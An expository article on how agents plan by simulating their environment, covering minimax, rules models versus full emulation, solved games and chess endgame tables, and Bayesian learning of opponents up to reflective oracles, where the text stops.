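# Planning by internal simulation: when an agent can emulate its world and when it needs a partial model

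## What it means to plan inside a model

An agent plans by internal simulation when it runs a model of its surroundings to predict the result of each available action, then takes the action with the best predicted result. People do this when they think through a negotiation before it starts, and computers do it when they play board games. Researchers in game theory, control engineering and artificial intelligence all study the method, often under different names.

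Chess became a standard example early. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, chose the game partly because its moves and its goal, checkmate, are sharply defined. A computer can therefore work out exactly how any move changes the board, but it cannot predict the opponent's next move with the same certainty, which causes most of the difficulty of planning against an opponent.

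### Agents, policies and trees

An agent is whatever chooses the actions, and its environment is everything outside it that responds to those actions. In a chess game seen from White's side, White is the agent, and the usual formal setting counts both the board and Black as the environment. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, a post from a 2024 research project on what makes something an agent, describes this setting as a loop. The agent receives an observation, updates its internal state and outputs an action. The environment then receives the action, updates its own state and outputs the next observation. The same description applies from Black's side, with White as part of the environment. This symmetry causes problems when both players try to simulate each other.

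A policy is a rule that gives a player's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in every situation the player may face. Shannon used the game theorists' word "strategy" for this and gave two deliberately terrible examples from chess. One player numbers the legal moves by some standard procedure and always plays the first; another picks a legal move at random. Both policies are complete, and neither involves planning. Some policies without planning do well. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* points out that the rule "stay against the left wall" always reaches the exit in a maze without loops. A giant table that lists the right action for every possible history would do well anywhere, if anyone could write it down.

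A game tree contains every possible sequence of legal moves from a given position. In chess, White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies to each, so the tree has 400 branches after one move by each side.

Minimax is the rule of choosing the move whose worst outcome, over all the opponent's replies, is best. Shannon drew a small case in which White has three moves (labelled A, B and C here), Black has three replies to each, and each of the nine resulting positions has a score from White's point of view. The lowest score that can follow A is +1, compared with −7 for B and −6 for C, so White plays A.

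### Three kinds of program that people call a simulation

*Model-Based RL*, a set of McGill University lecture slides on reinforcement learning, defines a model as anything the agent can use to predict how the environment will respond to its actions. This definition covers quite different programs, and people arguing about whether an agent can "simulate its world" often misunderstand each other because they have different programs in mind.

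A full emulation computes everything the environment will do in response to the agent's actions, including the opponent's replies. A partial model leaves out, simplifies or leaves undetermined some of this. A rules model is partial because it applies the rules to the moves it is given for both sides, but doesn't determine which moves the opponent will choose. It is an unusually good partial model, since it makes no mistakes about the part it covers. A program that tracked only how many pieces each side had left would be a much worse one.

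A little notation makes the difference plain. Write T(s, m) for the position that results when a player makes move m in position s. Write π(s) for the move that this particular opponent will make in position s. If White plays a in position s, Black then faces T(s, a), and the next position in which White has to move is

T( T(s, a), π(T(s, a)) ).

A full emulation needs both functions. A rules model is T alone.

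A chess program has an exact T. Shannon listed what a position must record: where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which affects castling), the last move (which affects en passant captures) and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move (which affects the fifty-move draw). Chess has no chance events or hidden information, so these items determine the legal moves and their results. Shannon called making a machine play merely legal chess "trivial". For simplicity, he left out the draw by threefold repetition, which requires a record of earlier positions. Modern programs keep that record, so their T is complete.

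It lacks π. T is the same program whether the opponent always makes the first move on the list, moves at random, or is a grandmaster. A full emulation would have to be a different program for each, and for the grandmaster it would have to reproduce how that person picks moves, on that day, with that much time left on the clock. Knowing that the opponent is strong does not supply π. *Optimization*, a reference entry that Eliezer Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, points out that anyone who plays Magnus Carlsen or the chess engine Stockfish can easily predict that the opponent will win. That prediction is reliable, but it does not specify which moves the opponent will make.

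If White did have π, chess would become something like a one-person puzzle. At each of Black's turns, the tree would have one branch instead of about thirty (or, if Black moves partly at random, a set of branches with known odds). White would only have to find a path that ends in mate.

Without π, a program needs something to put in its place. Shannon put in an assumption, that Black will make the reply that is worst for White. If V(s) is the score of a position for White, his rule is to choose the move a that gives the largest value of

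min over b of V( T( T(s, a), b ) ),

where b runs over Black's legal replies. The expression has the same shape as the one for a full emulation, except that a minimum stands where π stood. The minimum is a guess about Black, or a precaution against Black; it contains no information about who Black is.

*Model-Based RL* sorts other substitutes for π by their output. A distribution model gives every possible next state with its probability, which in chess would be a list of Black's replies and how likely each one is. A sample model draws a single next state according to those probabilities. An expectation model gives the average next state. Averages suit some problems with numerical states, but according to the slides, one cannot in general run such a model forward step by step, because the prediction is blurred. In chess, for example, the average of a position with a knight on f3 and one with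 a knight on h3 is not a chess position.

### Trying many options and acting once

A chess program does two quite different things when it plans. Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* (2019) provides names for them. Researchers apply the word "optimisation" to anything that reliably hits a small target in a large space of possibilities, and Demski thought the word covered both selection and control.

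Selection means trying many options and keeping the best. The usual optimization algorithms work this way. They construct one candidate after another, get a score for each, and return a single answer after many rounds. They can construct any candidate in the search space. Trying a bad candidate wastes only the time spent on it and does not make the next one any worse.

Control means acting once, along one path. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which uses sensor readings to adjust its steering during its only flight. Each adjustment affects where the missile ends up and which adjustments it can make later. The other flights it could have made never happen, so nobody can score them directly.

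Demski admits that he has no formal definition of selection and control, and he finds counterexamples to several candidates. Perfect feedback does not define selection, because he counts game-tree search as selection even though it works with rough estimates of how good a position is, and a thermostat with a flawless thermometer is still a controller. Defining selection as choices that do not affect later choices also fails. In a row of slot machines with fixed odds, pulling one lever leaves the other machines exactly as good as before, but every pull wins or loses real money, and Demski calls that control. The candidate he likes best is that only the final result matters in selection, while in control each outcome matters as it arrives. Evolution by natural selection is his counterexample, because it has no final result. He suggests that the two words may name two ways of analysing a system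 more than two kinds of system.

The vagueness matters little for chess, because a chess program shows both activities clearly. It is a controller over the course of a game, which it plays only once, without taking moves back, and can lose through one bad choice. Between moves, it selects. It can try a queen sacrifice in its rules model, see what follows, undo it and try a quieter move, repeating this process thousands of times without changing the real board. Demski describes putting a search inside a controller in this way as the best known way to build very powerful controllers.

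In every method of planning, a search can find options that score well in the model but turn out badly in the world. In Shannon's small tree, move A was right because the worst reply to B leads to −7. If the actual opponent would never find that reply and would lose a rook after B, the search has still solved the model's problem correctly by returning A, but White has passed up a better game. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A program that predicts blunders from Black can return a high-scoring line that loses to an ordinary defence. Searching longer does not help in either case, because the fault lies in whatever took the place of π, and a longer search only fits the answer more closely to that fault.

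Demski regards confusing these two standards as mistaking the map for the territory. A reader who commented on the essay added that if the model does not match the world, a system may search thoroughly for good plans and improve nothing outside itself. Another comment, written later as a review, distinguishes the two processes by what they act on. Selection sets variables in a model, which may not correspond to anything real. A thermostat changes the temperature of an actual room, and can do so without predicting the temperature a few minutes ahead.

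The vocabulary varies between sources. *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive*, a post from May 2026, also contrasts two kinds of optimisation, but it uses "selective" for behaviour that some outside process has filtered, such as antibiotic resistance in bacteria, and "predictive" for behaviour guided by forecasts. Tree search in the game Connect Four is predictive in this sense, though Demski would call it selection. The two schemes do not conflict, because the post's distinction is based on where the behaviour came from, and Demski's on whether the system can try options before it commits itself. From here on, "selection" has Demski's meaning.

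### Whether search is only a fallback

In a comment on Demski's essay, a reader with a background in control engineering argued that people resort to search when they have not worked out how their actions affect the result, and no longer need it once they have. The essay can give the opposite impression, that control is what an agent falls back on when it lacks the resources to search. If a hot tub is at 60 degrees Fahrenheit and its owner wants it at 102, one could simulate many schedules for switching the heater on and off and compare them. None would do better than the obvious rule of leaving the heater on while the water is too cold and off while it is too hot.

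Shannon had already described games for which this is true. In Nim, players take matches from several piles. To find out who can win, a player writes the number of matches in each pile in binary, one number under another, and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move loses against correct play; otherwise that player can win. With piles of 3, 4 and 5, the numbers are 011, 100 and 101, and the middle column has a single 1. Taking two matches from the pile of 3 leaves 001, 100 and 101. Every count is now even, so the opponent loses against correct play. A machine with this formula only has to look at the results of its own next move, and Shannon reports that someone had already built one that played perfectly. Some chess endings can also be played by explicit rules. In 1914 Torres y Quevedo built a device that used such rules to play king and rook against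 king, and it forced mate however its human opponent defended.

Demski agreed with much of the objection but disagreed that control is for known situations and search is for unknown ones. He replied that search works best when the agent has a good model. Chess is his extreme case, because the rules are perfectly known and the game has no randomness or hidden information. An agent that knows little about its situation can set up neither an ideal controller nor a useful search. The objector answered that control engineers also deal with uncertainty, and have formulas for making the best estimate from noisy instruments. He said that someone who searches through purely simulated outcomes is instead uncertain about how to do the mathematics.

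That last remark seems to settle most of the dispute. An agent can lack facts about the world, or it can lack a way to calculate the best action from those facts. Search makes up for a missing method of calculation but not for missing facts. Chess players know all the rules but have no formula for the best move, and Shannon doubted that anyone would find a simple and exact one, because the rules are so arbitrary. So the objector is right that a formula makes search pointless, and Demski is right that search is worth running only with a good model.

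However, chess is an ideal case only with respect to T. Demski's description, with its perfectly known rules and nothing hidden, fits the board but not Black, whose policy White cannot see. Planners can often ignore Black's policy because of a fact about games of this type that Shannon took from game theory. In every chess position, either one side can force a win or both sides can force a draw. A program that could search the entire tree would therefore need no knowledge of Black to get the result its position guarantees. It would need π only to do better than that, for instance to win a drawn position against someone who errs. But no computer can search the entire tree, and few situations outside board games come with such a guarantee.

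### Questions to answer before simulating

An agent that plans inside a model must first determine whether it has the time and memory to compute the whole environment, including its opponent. If it can't because it lacks the opponent's program, it must estimate how much the opponent's past moves reveal about the next one. The opponent may also be simulating the agent, in which case it is unclear whether either calculation can finish. When the agent can't predict the opponent, it still has to substitute some policy for π, and it needs a reason for assuming a perfect opponent, a typical one or a mixture of several.

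The agent then has to decide which lines of the tree to follow, how far to follow them before settling for an estimate, whether to play out a sample of random futures instead, and when to stop computing and move. Outside chess, T is usually a simplification or learned from limited experience, so the agent also has to decide how many steps ahead to trust it. It may also have good reason to think that every model it can write down is wrong, in which case it needs a way to choose that doesn't depend on one of them being right.

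## Checking whether the whole world can be computed

An agent can run a full emulation of its environment only if it can answer yes to four questions:

1. Does it know the rules, so that it can compute what each action does?
2. Can it see the whole of the present state?
3. Does it have the opponent's program, including any stored data and random numbers that the program uses?
4. Does it have enough time and memory to finish the computation before it must act?

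An agent that doesn't know the rules has to estimate T from experience. Each prediction in its simulation starts from the previous one, so errors can grow with every step.

If part of the state is hidden, the agent has many possible starting positions instead of one. Game theorists call the positions that a player cannot tell apart an information set. In ordinary chess, every information set contains exactly one position. In Reconnaissance Blind Chess, players cannot see the opponent's pieces and must use a sensing action to inspect part of the board, so *On the Complexity of Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (2018) measures the size of the game in information sets. A player has to make the same choice in every position in an information set, so it cannot look up the best move for each one. According to *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025), programs for such games instead keep values for information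 sets. They look for strategies close to a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

An agent that doesn't have the opponent's program needs a substitute for π, such as Shannon's minimum over all legal replies. If it doesn't have enough time or memory, it must stop the simulation early and estimate the rest. Chess players can answer yes to the first two questions but rarely to the third. Their answer to the fourth depends on how many futures they want to examine.

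### One future and all futures

Suppose White does have Black's program. White can then simulate one future by choosing a policy for itself and alternating between the two players until the game ends. A game of 80 plies needs 80 applications of T, which take far less than a second, and 40 runs of Black's program. If that program normally searches for a minute per move, those runs take 40 minutes on the same hardware.

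One future shows only what happens under one plan. To find the best plan, White has to compare futures, and their number grows exponentially. If every position offers b legal moves, there are b^d lines of play after d plies.

Tic-tac-toe is small enough that all its possible games can be counted. The first player has nine squares to choose from, the second has eight, and so on, which gives at most 9! = 362,880 orders of play. *An estimation method for game complexity* (Yong and Yong, 2019) gives the actual number of games as 255,168, which is lower because many games end before the board is full.

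For chess, the lecture slides in University of Waterloo's *Adversarial Search* assume about 35 legal moves per position and a game length of about 100 plies. That gives 35^100, or about 10^154, lines of play, too many for any computer to list. Shannon's older estimate was 10^120. Hsu (2013), in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, explains that Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves per position, which gives roughly 1,000 combinations of a White move and a Black reply, and 40 such pairs per game, which gives 1,000^40, or 10^120. Shannon added that a machine checking one line per microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move, though the division gives about 10^106 years. Neither estimate is a measurement, and they differ only because they assume different game lengths and numbers of legal moves.

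Yong and Yong found a way to estimate such numbers without listing the games. Their program plays a game at random, multiplies together the number of legal moves at each turn, and averages this product over many random games. A game whose product is X comes up with probability 1/X, so each possible game adds X × 1/X = 1 to the expected average, and the average approaches the total number of games. In ten trials of 2,000 random tic-tac-toe games each, the estimates ranged from 248,988 to 260,562. A program can thus estimate the number of games in a whole tree from a small sample, but this number does not identify the best move.

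If White had Black's program, Black's turns would no longer branch, but White would still have 50 decisions in a 100-ply game. With 35 options at each decision, that makes 35^50, or about 10^77, possible sequences. An agent can therefore answer yes to the first three questions and still be unable to compare all its options.

### Counting positions instead of lines

Different sequences of moves often lead to the same position. In chess, White can advance the queen's pawn two squares and then the c-pawn, or the c-pawn first, and the position will be the same if Black makes the same reply in between. In tic-tac-toe, a full board with five crosses and four noughts could arise in up to 5! × 4! = 2,880 orders. The course notes *Adversarial Search and Games* give 5,478 distinct tic-tac-toe positions, far fewer than the 255,168 games.

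A program that stores the value of each position in a table has to work out that value only once, however many lines lead there. This saves a huge amount of time, but the table needs an entry for every position. Plain minimax uses far less memory but takes longer. *Adversarial Search and Games* gives its time as proportional to b^m, where b is the number of legal moves at each position and m is the greatest depth of the tree. Its memory is proportional to only b × m, because it keeps only the line it is following and the alternatives along it. For chess, that is a few thousand moves.

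The best current estimate of the number of legal chess positions is 4.82 × 10^44, with a margin of 0.03 × 10^44 at 95% confidence (Tromp, 2025, *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*). Tromp and several helpers first defined a set of about 8.7 × 10^45 arrangements that includes every legal position, and numbered them so that a computer could pick one at random. They drew two million and, for each, found either a game that leads to it or a proof that no game can. Between five and six per cent were legal, and they multiplied that share by the size of the set to get the estimate.

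Most of these positions look very different from those in ordinary games. Gourion proved that fewer than 4 × 10^37 legal diagrams contain no promoted pieces, so nearly all of Tromp's total comes from positions in which pawns have become extra queens, rooks, bishops or knights. A program can ignore these positions only if it can prove that they don't affect the result.

The number of positions is far smaller than 10^120 but still too large to enumerate. A million computers, each processing a billion positions per second, would need about 10^22 years to go through them once.

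Merging lines of play is also safe only if the future does not depend on how the players reached the position. Under one rule of Go, positional superko, a player may not recreate any earlier board position, so two identical boards can have different legal moves. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) describes a solver that handles this correctly. On a board of 4 by 7 points, the rule changes the result. The proofs grow about tenfold for every two or three points added to the board, and even a 6 by 6 board is still too large to solve, while standard Go uses 19 by 19.

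### Games that computers have solved

Solving a game means finding its result when both sides play perfectly. An ultra-weak solution gives only that result. For example, mathematicians can prove that the first player wins the board game Hex, but on large boards nobody knows a winning strategy. A weak solution also provides a strategy that achieves the result from the starting position. A strong solution gives the result for every position that can arise from legal play, including those reached only through bad moves.

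A weak solution takes much less work because it can skip most of the tree. To prove that White can at least draw, a program needs only one adequate move at each of White's turns, but it must cover every reply by Black. Alpha–beta search, which skips lines that cannot affect the result, reduces b^d positions to about b^(d/2) in the best case. For chess, this again comes to 10^77 because, as when White knew Black's program, only one side's moves branch.

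Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, few enough to make solving it a realistic goal. Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, proved that perfect play leads to a draw. They worked backward from the end of the game to compute the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 3.9 × 10^13 of them, and compressed the results into 237 gigabytes. They also worked forward from the opening. One program kept track of the proof and chose which positions to examine next, while others searched those positions until they reached the stored results.

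The forward search used guesses to decide where to work, but not as evidence. It first built an outline of the proof by treating any position with a high enough estimated score as a win. It then raised the required score repeatedly, until only proven results counted. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that the forward search examined 10^14 positions in total. Even with the database added, this is less than a millionth of the positions in the game.

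The project began in 1989 and, at its peak in 1992, used over 200 processors at once. The team finished the databases for up to eight pieces in 1996, after seven years, and then stopped because the rest was still too hard. When they restarted in 2001, newer computers repeated those seven years of work in a month. In the final year, about 50 computers ran continuously.

Othello is much larger, with an estimated 10^28 positions. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reports that it is also a draw. Takizawa listed the 2,958,551 distinct positions that can arise with 50 squares empty, ten moves into the game, and used an existing Othello program, Edax, to estimate the result of each. From these he chose 2,587 positions whose predicted results, if correct, would prove the draw. He then broke them down into about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, which a modified version of Edax solved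 to the end of the game. When a result contradicted the prediction, his procedure identified the additional positions to solve.

Edax searched about 1.5 × 10^18 positions. At the speed Takizawa gives, this would take a single 3-gigahertz processor core roughly 1,300 years, so he used a supercomputer. Much of the effort went into positions where one side already seemed to be winning easily. A player would trust the estimate there, but a proof requires searching those positions too.

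Connect Four is small enough for a strong solution. Yong and Yong estimate that there are about 8 × 10^28 possible games, but Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of positions at only about 10^14. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, produced an 89.6-gigabyte table that gives the result of every position. The computation took 47 hours on one processor core with 128 gigabytes of memory. The program first worked forward to find all the positions possible after each ply, using a compact representation that handles whole sets of positions at once. It then worked backward from the full board, marking a position as a win if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, otherwise a draw if some move leads to one, and otherwise a loss. The table confirms that the first player can always win by starting in the centre column.

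### How far chess endgame tables reach

Nobody has solved chess from the starting position, but computers have solved many of its endings strongly. A program builds an endgame table, or tablebase, for one particular set of pieces, such as king and rook against king, by working backward:

1. It lists every position of those pieces, with each side to move.
2. It marks the checkmates as lost for the player who is in check.
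3. It marks as a win every position from which the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent.
4. It marks as a loss every position in which all legal moves lead to a win for the opponent.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it finds no new wins or losses. The remaining positions are draws.

Chess needs the repetition because pieces can return to earlier squares, unlike in Connect Four, so the program can't simply work back one ply at a time from a full board. Captures and promotions also lead to positions outside the table. If White can take the rook, the program has to look up the result in a table with one piece fewer. If a pawn can promote, the program needs the tables in which that pawn is already a queen, rook, bishop or knight. To build all the eight-piece tables, a program therefore needs every seven-piece table first. It then builds the tables for eight-piece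 endings without pawns, followed by those with one pawn, then two, up to six.

As of 2026, the tables are complete for up to seven pieces, including both kings. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man made the first free seven-piece set, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* gives the size of that set as over 18 terabytes, compared with around 140 terabytes for an earlier set from 2012.

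Eight-piece tables exist for only some endings. *Op1*, an announcement by the free chess website Lichess, describes a collection that the physicist Marc Bourzutschky computed. It covers positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until there has been a capture, and a capture leads to a seven-piece table that already exists, so Bourzutschky could leave out most of the other eight-piece endings without risking errors. The collection takes up 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes) and contains only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions, but these make up about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach.

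A game of chess begins with 32 pieces, and a complete set of endgame tables for just eight would cover about 3.8 × 10^16 positions, nearly a hundred times as many as the seven-piece set. In May 2026, de Man, who posts on a chess programming forum as syzygy, released a program that could in principle build the eight-piece set on ordinary hardware (*disk-based 8-piece TB generator*). One of the first two tables he made, four knights against two rooks, took under six hours. But the full set needs 2,520 tables and between 1.5 and 2 petabytes of storage, and some single tables might take a month. He did not expect anyone to finish before the end of 2030.

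### A guarantee that needs no prediction

A complete search of chess would guarantee a result without any knowledge of Black, and a solved game already provides such a guarantee. If V is the result of the starting position under perfect play, a weak solution gives the agent a policy that earns at least V against every possible π. The checkers program will not lose to a world champion or to someone who moves at random, and it needs no information about which of them it is playing.

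However, the guarantee may be limited to a draw. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that their proof may not show how to win if one side makes a losing mistake. Takizawa likewise does not promise that his Othello player will take advantage of a blunder. Both proofs only had to show that a move was good enough for a draw, not whether it would also have won.

*Semi-Strongly solved* (Takizawa, 2024) proposes a level of solution that closes this gap without covering every position. It gives the right value and move wherever one player has played perfectly, whatever the other has played. It leaves out positions that arise only if both players have made mistakes, since a perfect player never meets them. For Connect Four, this makes the solution more than 9,000 times smaller than a strong one. Takizawa also completed a semi-strong solution of Othello on a 6 by 6 board, which is smaller than the standard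 one, but a strong solution was still too large because the attempt to list the game's positions ran out of storage after 4 × 10^12.

Even with a strong solution, an agent can't predict the result of a game between imperfect players. The Lichess tables show that White had a winning position in a 1976 game between Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi, two of the best players in the world, but the game ended in a draw. A table also rates all drawing moves as equal, although one may set a trap that a tired opponent would fall into and another may let that opponent draw easily.

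## Predicting an opponent whose program is unknown

An agent that wants to set a trap has to know something about how its opponent chooses moves. Without the opponent's program, it can judge only from the moves it has seen, and many different programs would have produced the same moves. In a very small game, these programs can be counted.

### A game with 1,024 possible opponents

The agent moves first, then alternates with its opponent until each has made two moves. The agent chooses up or down on each of its turns, and the opponent chooses left or right, so there are 2^4 = 16 lines of play. The table gives the agent's score for each.

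| Agent's first move | Opponent's reply | Agent's second move | Score if the opponent ends with left | Score if the opponent ends with right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | left | up | 3 | 5 |
| up | left | down | 1 | 9 |
| up | right | up | 4 | 6 |
| up | right | down | 2 | 8 |
| down | left | up | 0 | 10 |
| down | left | down | 2 | 7 |
| down | right | up | 1 | 9 |
| down | right | down | 5 | 6 |

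The opponent may have to choose in ten situations: after each of the agent's two possible first moves, and at the end of each of the eight rows. A deterministic policy fixes one of two choices in each situation, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 deterministic policies. There are infinitely many more policies if the opponent can choose partly at random.

If the agent knows the opponent's policy, it only has to compare four lines of play, one for each pair of its own moves. Against an opponent that always goes right, these lines score 6, 8, 9 and 6, so the best plan is to go down and then up, which scores 9.

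If the agent doesn't know the opponent's policy, it has to consider all 16 lines. Minimax works backward through them. Suppose the agent starts with up. If the opponent replies left, going up again guarantees 3 points and going down only 1. If the opponent replies right, going up guarantees 4 and going down 2. Starting with up therefore guarantees 3 points. The same calculation gives 2 for starting with down, so minimax chooses up.

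The agent is guaranteed at least 3 points against all 1,024 opponents, although it has not emulated any of them. Each play of the game passes through only two of the opponent's ten situations, so only two of the opponent's choices can affect the score, and the search covers both options in every situation. An opponent that randomizes can't bring the agent's average below 3 either, because every possible score is at least 3. However, minimax can score lower than necessary against a harmless opponent. It earns 6 points instead of 9 against the opponent that always goes right.

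Suppose the agent follows minimax and sees the opponent go right twice. This reveals two of the opponent's ten choices and leaves 2^8 = 256 policies that fit what the agent saw. Half of them would respond to down by going left and half by going right, so the agent still cannot tell what would happen if it started with down.

If the opponent used the same policy in every game, the agent could learn everything it needed in four games by trying each pair of its own moves once. It would then have seen six of the policy's ten choices. The other four come after replies that this opponent never makes, so 16 policies would still fit what the agent had seen, but all of them would lead to the same replies in every game.

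An opponent that remembers earlier games is much harder to predict. Its policy for two consecutive games has to cover ten situations in the first game and another ten after each of the 16 ways the first game can go. That makes 170 situations, and so 2^170 possible policies, or about 1.5 × 10^51. Whatever the agent sees in the first game, all 1,024 ways of playing the second remain possible. To predict anything, the agent has to assume that some policies are more likely than others.

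### Learning the opponent by Bayes' rule

The usual way to do this is to list candidate policies, give each a starting weight (its prior probability), and update the weights after each move. Write w_i for the weight of candidate i, and p_i(m) for the probability that this candidate gives to move m in the current position. The agent's own prediction is the weighted average

P(m) = w_1 p_1(m) + w_2 p_2(m) + …

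After the opponent makes move m, each weight w_i becomes w_i p_i(m) / P(m). Candidates that gave the move a high probability gain weight, and those that ruled it out drop to zero weight.

An agent that starts with equal weights on all 1,024 policies can't generalize. However many choices it has seen, it still gives left and right equal probability in every situation it hasn't seen. In the first game, it would start with down, because it expects to earn an average of 5.25 points from down and 5 from up. If the opponent went left twice, the agent would earn 0.

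An agent learns faster if its prior favours regular behaviour. Suppose it considers three candidates: the opponent always goes left (weight 1/4), always goes right (1/4), or tosses a fair coin for each move (1/2). After the agent sees two moves to the right, the weight of "always left" drops to zero, "always right" rises to 2/3, and the coin falls to 1/3. The agent now expects the next move to be to the right with probability 5/6, and its best plan is to start with down and try for the 9 points.

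If the opponent's true policy is on the agent's list of candidates with weight w, the weighted average of the candidates' predictions gives every sequence of moves at least w times its true probability. The agent's total surprise over its life can therefore exceed that of someone who knew the policy from the beginning by at most log₂(1/w) bits, which is 10 bits with equal weights on 1,024 policies. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) give a limit on the agent's total prediction loss that is proportional to log(1/w). They also restate a 1962 theorem of Blackwell and Dubins that the agent's predictions converge on the true probabilities, even for events far in the future. The opponent's behavior can change over time, because a candidate may itself be a program that learns.

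These guarantees depend on realizability, the condition that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Suppose the opponent alternates between going right twice in one game and left twice in the next. The agent with three candidates rules out "always right" at the first move to the left and is then certain that it faces a coin. No later evidence can change this belief, since the coin is the only candidate left. The agent expects 5.25 points per game but gets 6 and 0 in turn, an average of 3. Minimax would average 4.5, and an agent that knew the pattern would average 6. The agent applied Bayes' rule correctly, but its candidates did not include the true opponent. A later section covers methods for agents that suspect any list of candidates they consider will omit the true one.

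### When the opponent is also learning

The list is harder to write when the opponent is also a learner, because its moves depend on what it believes about the agent. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved the main positive result for this case. In their model, players repeat one game forever and see each other's actions. Each player knows its own payoffs, holds a belief about the others' strategies, and chooses the strategy that maximizes its expected total payoff, with later rounds counting for less. The players don't need to know one another's payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

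The result also requires each player's belief to be compatible with the strategies the others actually use. A belief is compatible if it gives those strategies some positive probability, however small, which game theorists call a grain of truth. The players then learn to predict future play, and their play eventually comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by switching strategy.

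The proof starts from the fact that Bayesian predictions converge. Once all the players predict play almost correctly, each is choosing a best reply to something close to the truth. However, a player may still be wrong about what would have happened after moves that nobody made. Kalai and Lehrer therefore construct other strategies that respond to such moves just as the player feared and lead to nearly the same play.

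In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every belief over a certain list of strategies contains a grain of truth. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a player a higher payoff in that round, but both players do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player considers only strategies that cooperate until a fixed round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. The list also includes a strategy with no fixed round, which defects only after the other player has. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that the best reply to any belief about this list is also on the list. The player cooperates until a defection seems near enough, then defects. Two such players either cooperate forever or, after some round, defect forever.

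This no longer holds once a single ordinary strategy, tit for tat, is added to the list. Tit for tat cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. A player who might be facing it can have reason to offer cooperation again after a defection, which no strategy on the list does. The best reply is then outside the list, so two players who reply this way no longer have a grain of truth.

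Adding the missing reply to the list can leave another reply missing, as Meulemans and colleagues explain. If player 1's best reply is missing from player 2's list, adding it changes player 2's beliefs. That may change player 2's own best reply to one missing from player 1's list. Adding that reply changes player 1's beliefs in turn, so the problem can repeat. The players need a list that already contains the best replies to every reasonable belief about the list itself. Finding a large list of this kind is the grain of truth problem.

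### Two reasons to expect failure

Nachbar's *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) showed that in many repeated games, players with sufficiently varied beliefs will each choose a strategy that the other was certain they would not choose. He generalized the result in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003).

Matching pennies illustrates the idea of the proof. Two players simultaneously put down a penny each; player 1 wins if the sides match, and player 2 wins otherwise. Suppose both players consider the same varied set of strategies and could learn to predict any strategy in it. Suppose also that the set contains S, a deterministic strategy that is player 1's best reply to player 1's own beliefs. The set should then also contain the strategy that always shows the opposite side from S, since swapping heads and tails is a simple change. If player 2 used that strategy,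 player 1 would lose every round by playing S. But player 1 could learn to predict it and then win every round. S therefore can't be a best reply, so at least one of the assumptions must be false.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions of the later version. The players must be able to learn to predict each other. The set of strategies must allow simple changes, such as renaming the actions, and must contain a nearly best reply in every case. For every strategy that randomizes, the set must also contain a deterministic one that uses only actions the randomizing strategy plays with more than some minimum probability. This condition, called purity, extends the argument about S to players who randomize.

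The theorem also applies only to certain games. No player may have an action that is always at least as good as the others, and a player who cannot randomize must do better by choosing after seeing the other's action than by choosing first and revealing the choice. Chess as a whole does not meet the second requirement, because a player with a perfect policy could publish it and still get at least the result that the starting position guarantees. But real players don't have perfect policies, and choosing an opening that the opponent hasn't prepared for looks more like matching pennies.

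Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reached a similar conclusion from different assumptions. They add to each payoff a small random amount drawn from a continuous range, and neither player knows the other's exact payoffs. In some very simple games, the players then almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately, and almost never come close to a Nash equilibrium.

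In matching pennies, a player who maximizes expected payoff has a reason to randomize only if heads and tails seem exactly equally good. With random amounts added to the payoffs, an exact tie has probability zero, so both players make definite choices. A player who could predict the other's choices would win every round, and the loser would then be choosing badly by its own predictions. The players therefore cannot both predict accurately and both choose rationally.

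Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar requires players to be able to learn more than they need to. For their play to converge on an equilibrium, they only need to be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy in some varied set. With this weaker requirement, learning is possible in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games, where players gain by making matching choices and so have no reason to hide their next move. Players of matching pennies do have a reason, so Norman's argument helps least with strictly competitive opponents, the kind a chess player faces.

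### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues found a large set of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about which strategy in the set an opponent is using. They used a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imagined device that programs can consult for answers to a fixed type of question. A question to a reflective oracle consists of a program, an input and a number p. The oracle returns 1 if the program outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than p, and 0 if that probability is less than p. The program may itself consult the oracle.

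This seems to lead to a paradox. A program could query the oracle on whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always returned 1, the program would always output 0, and if the oracle always returned 0, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be false.

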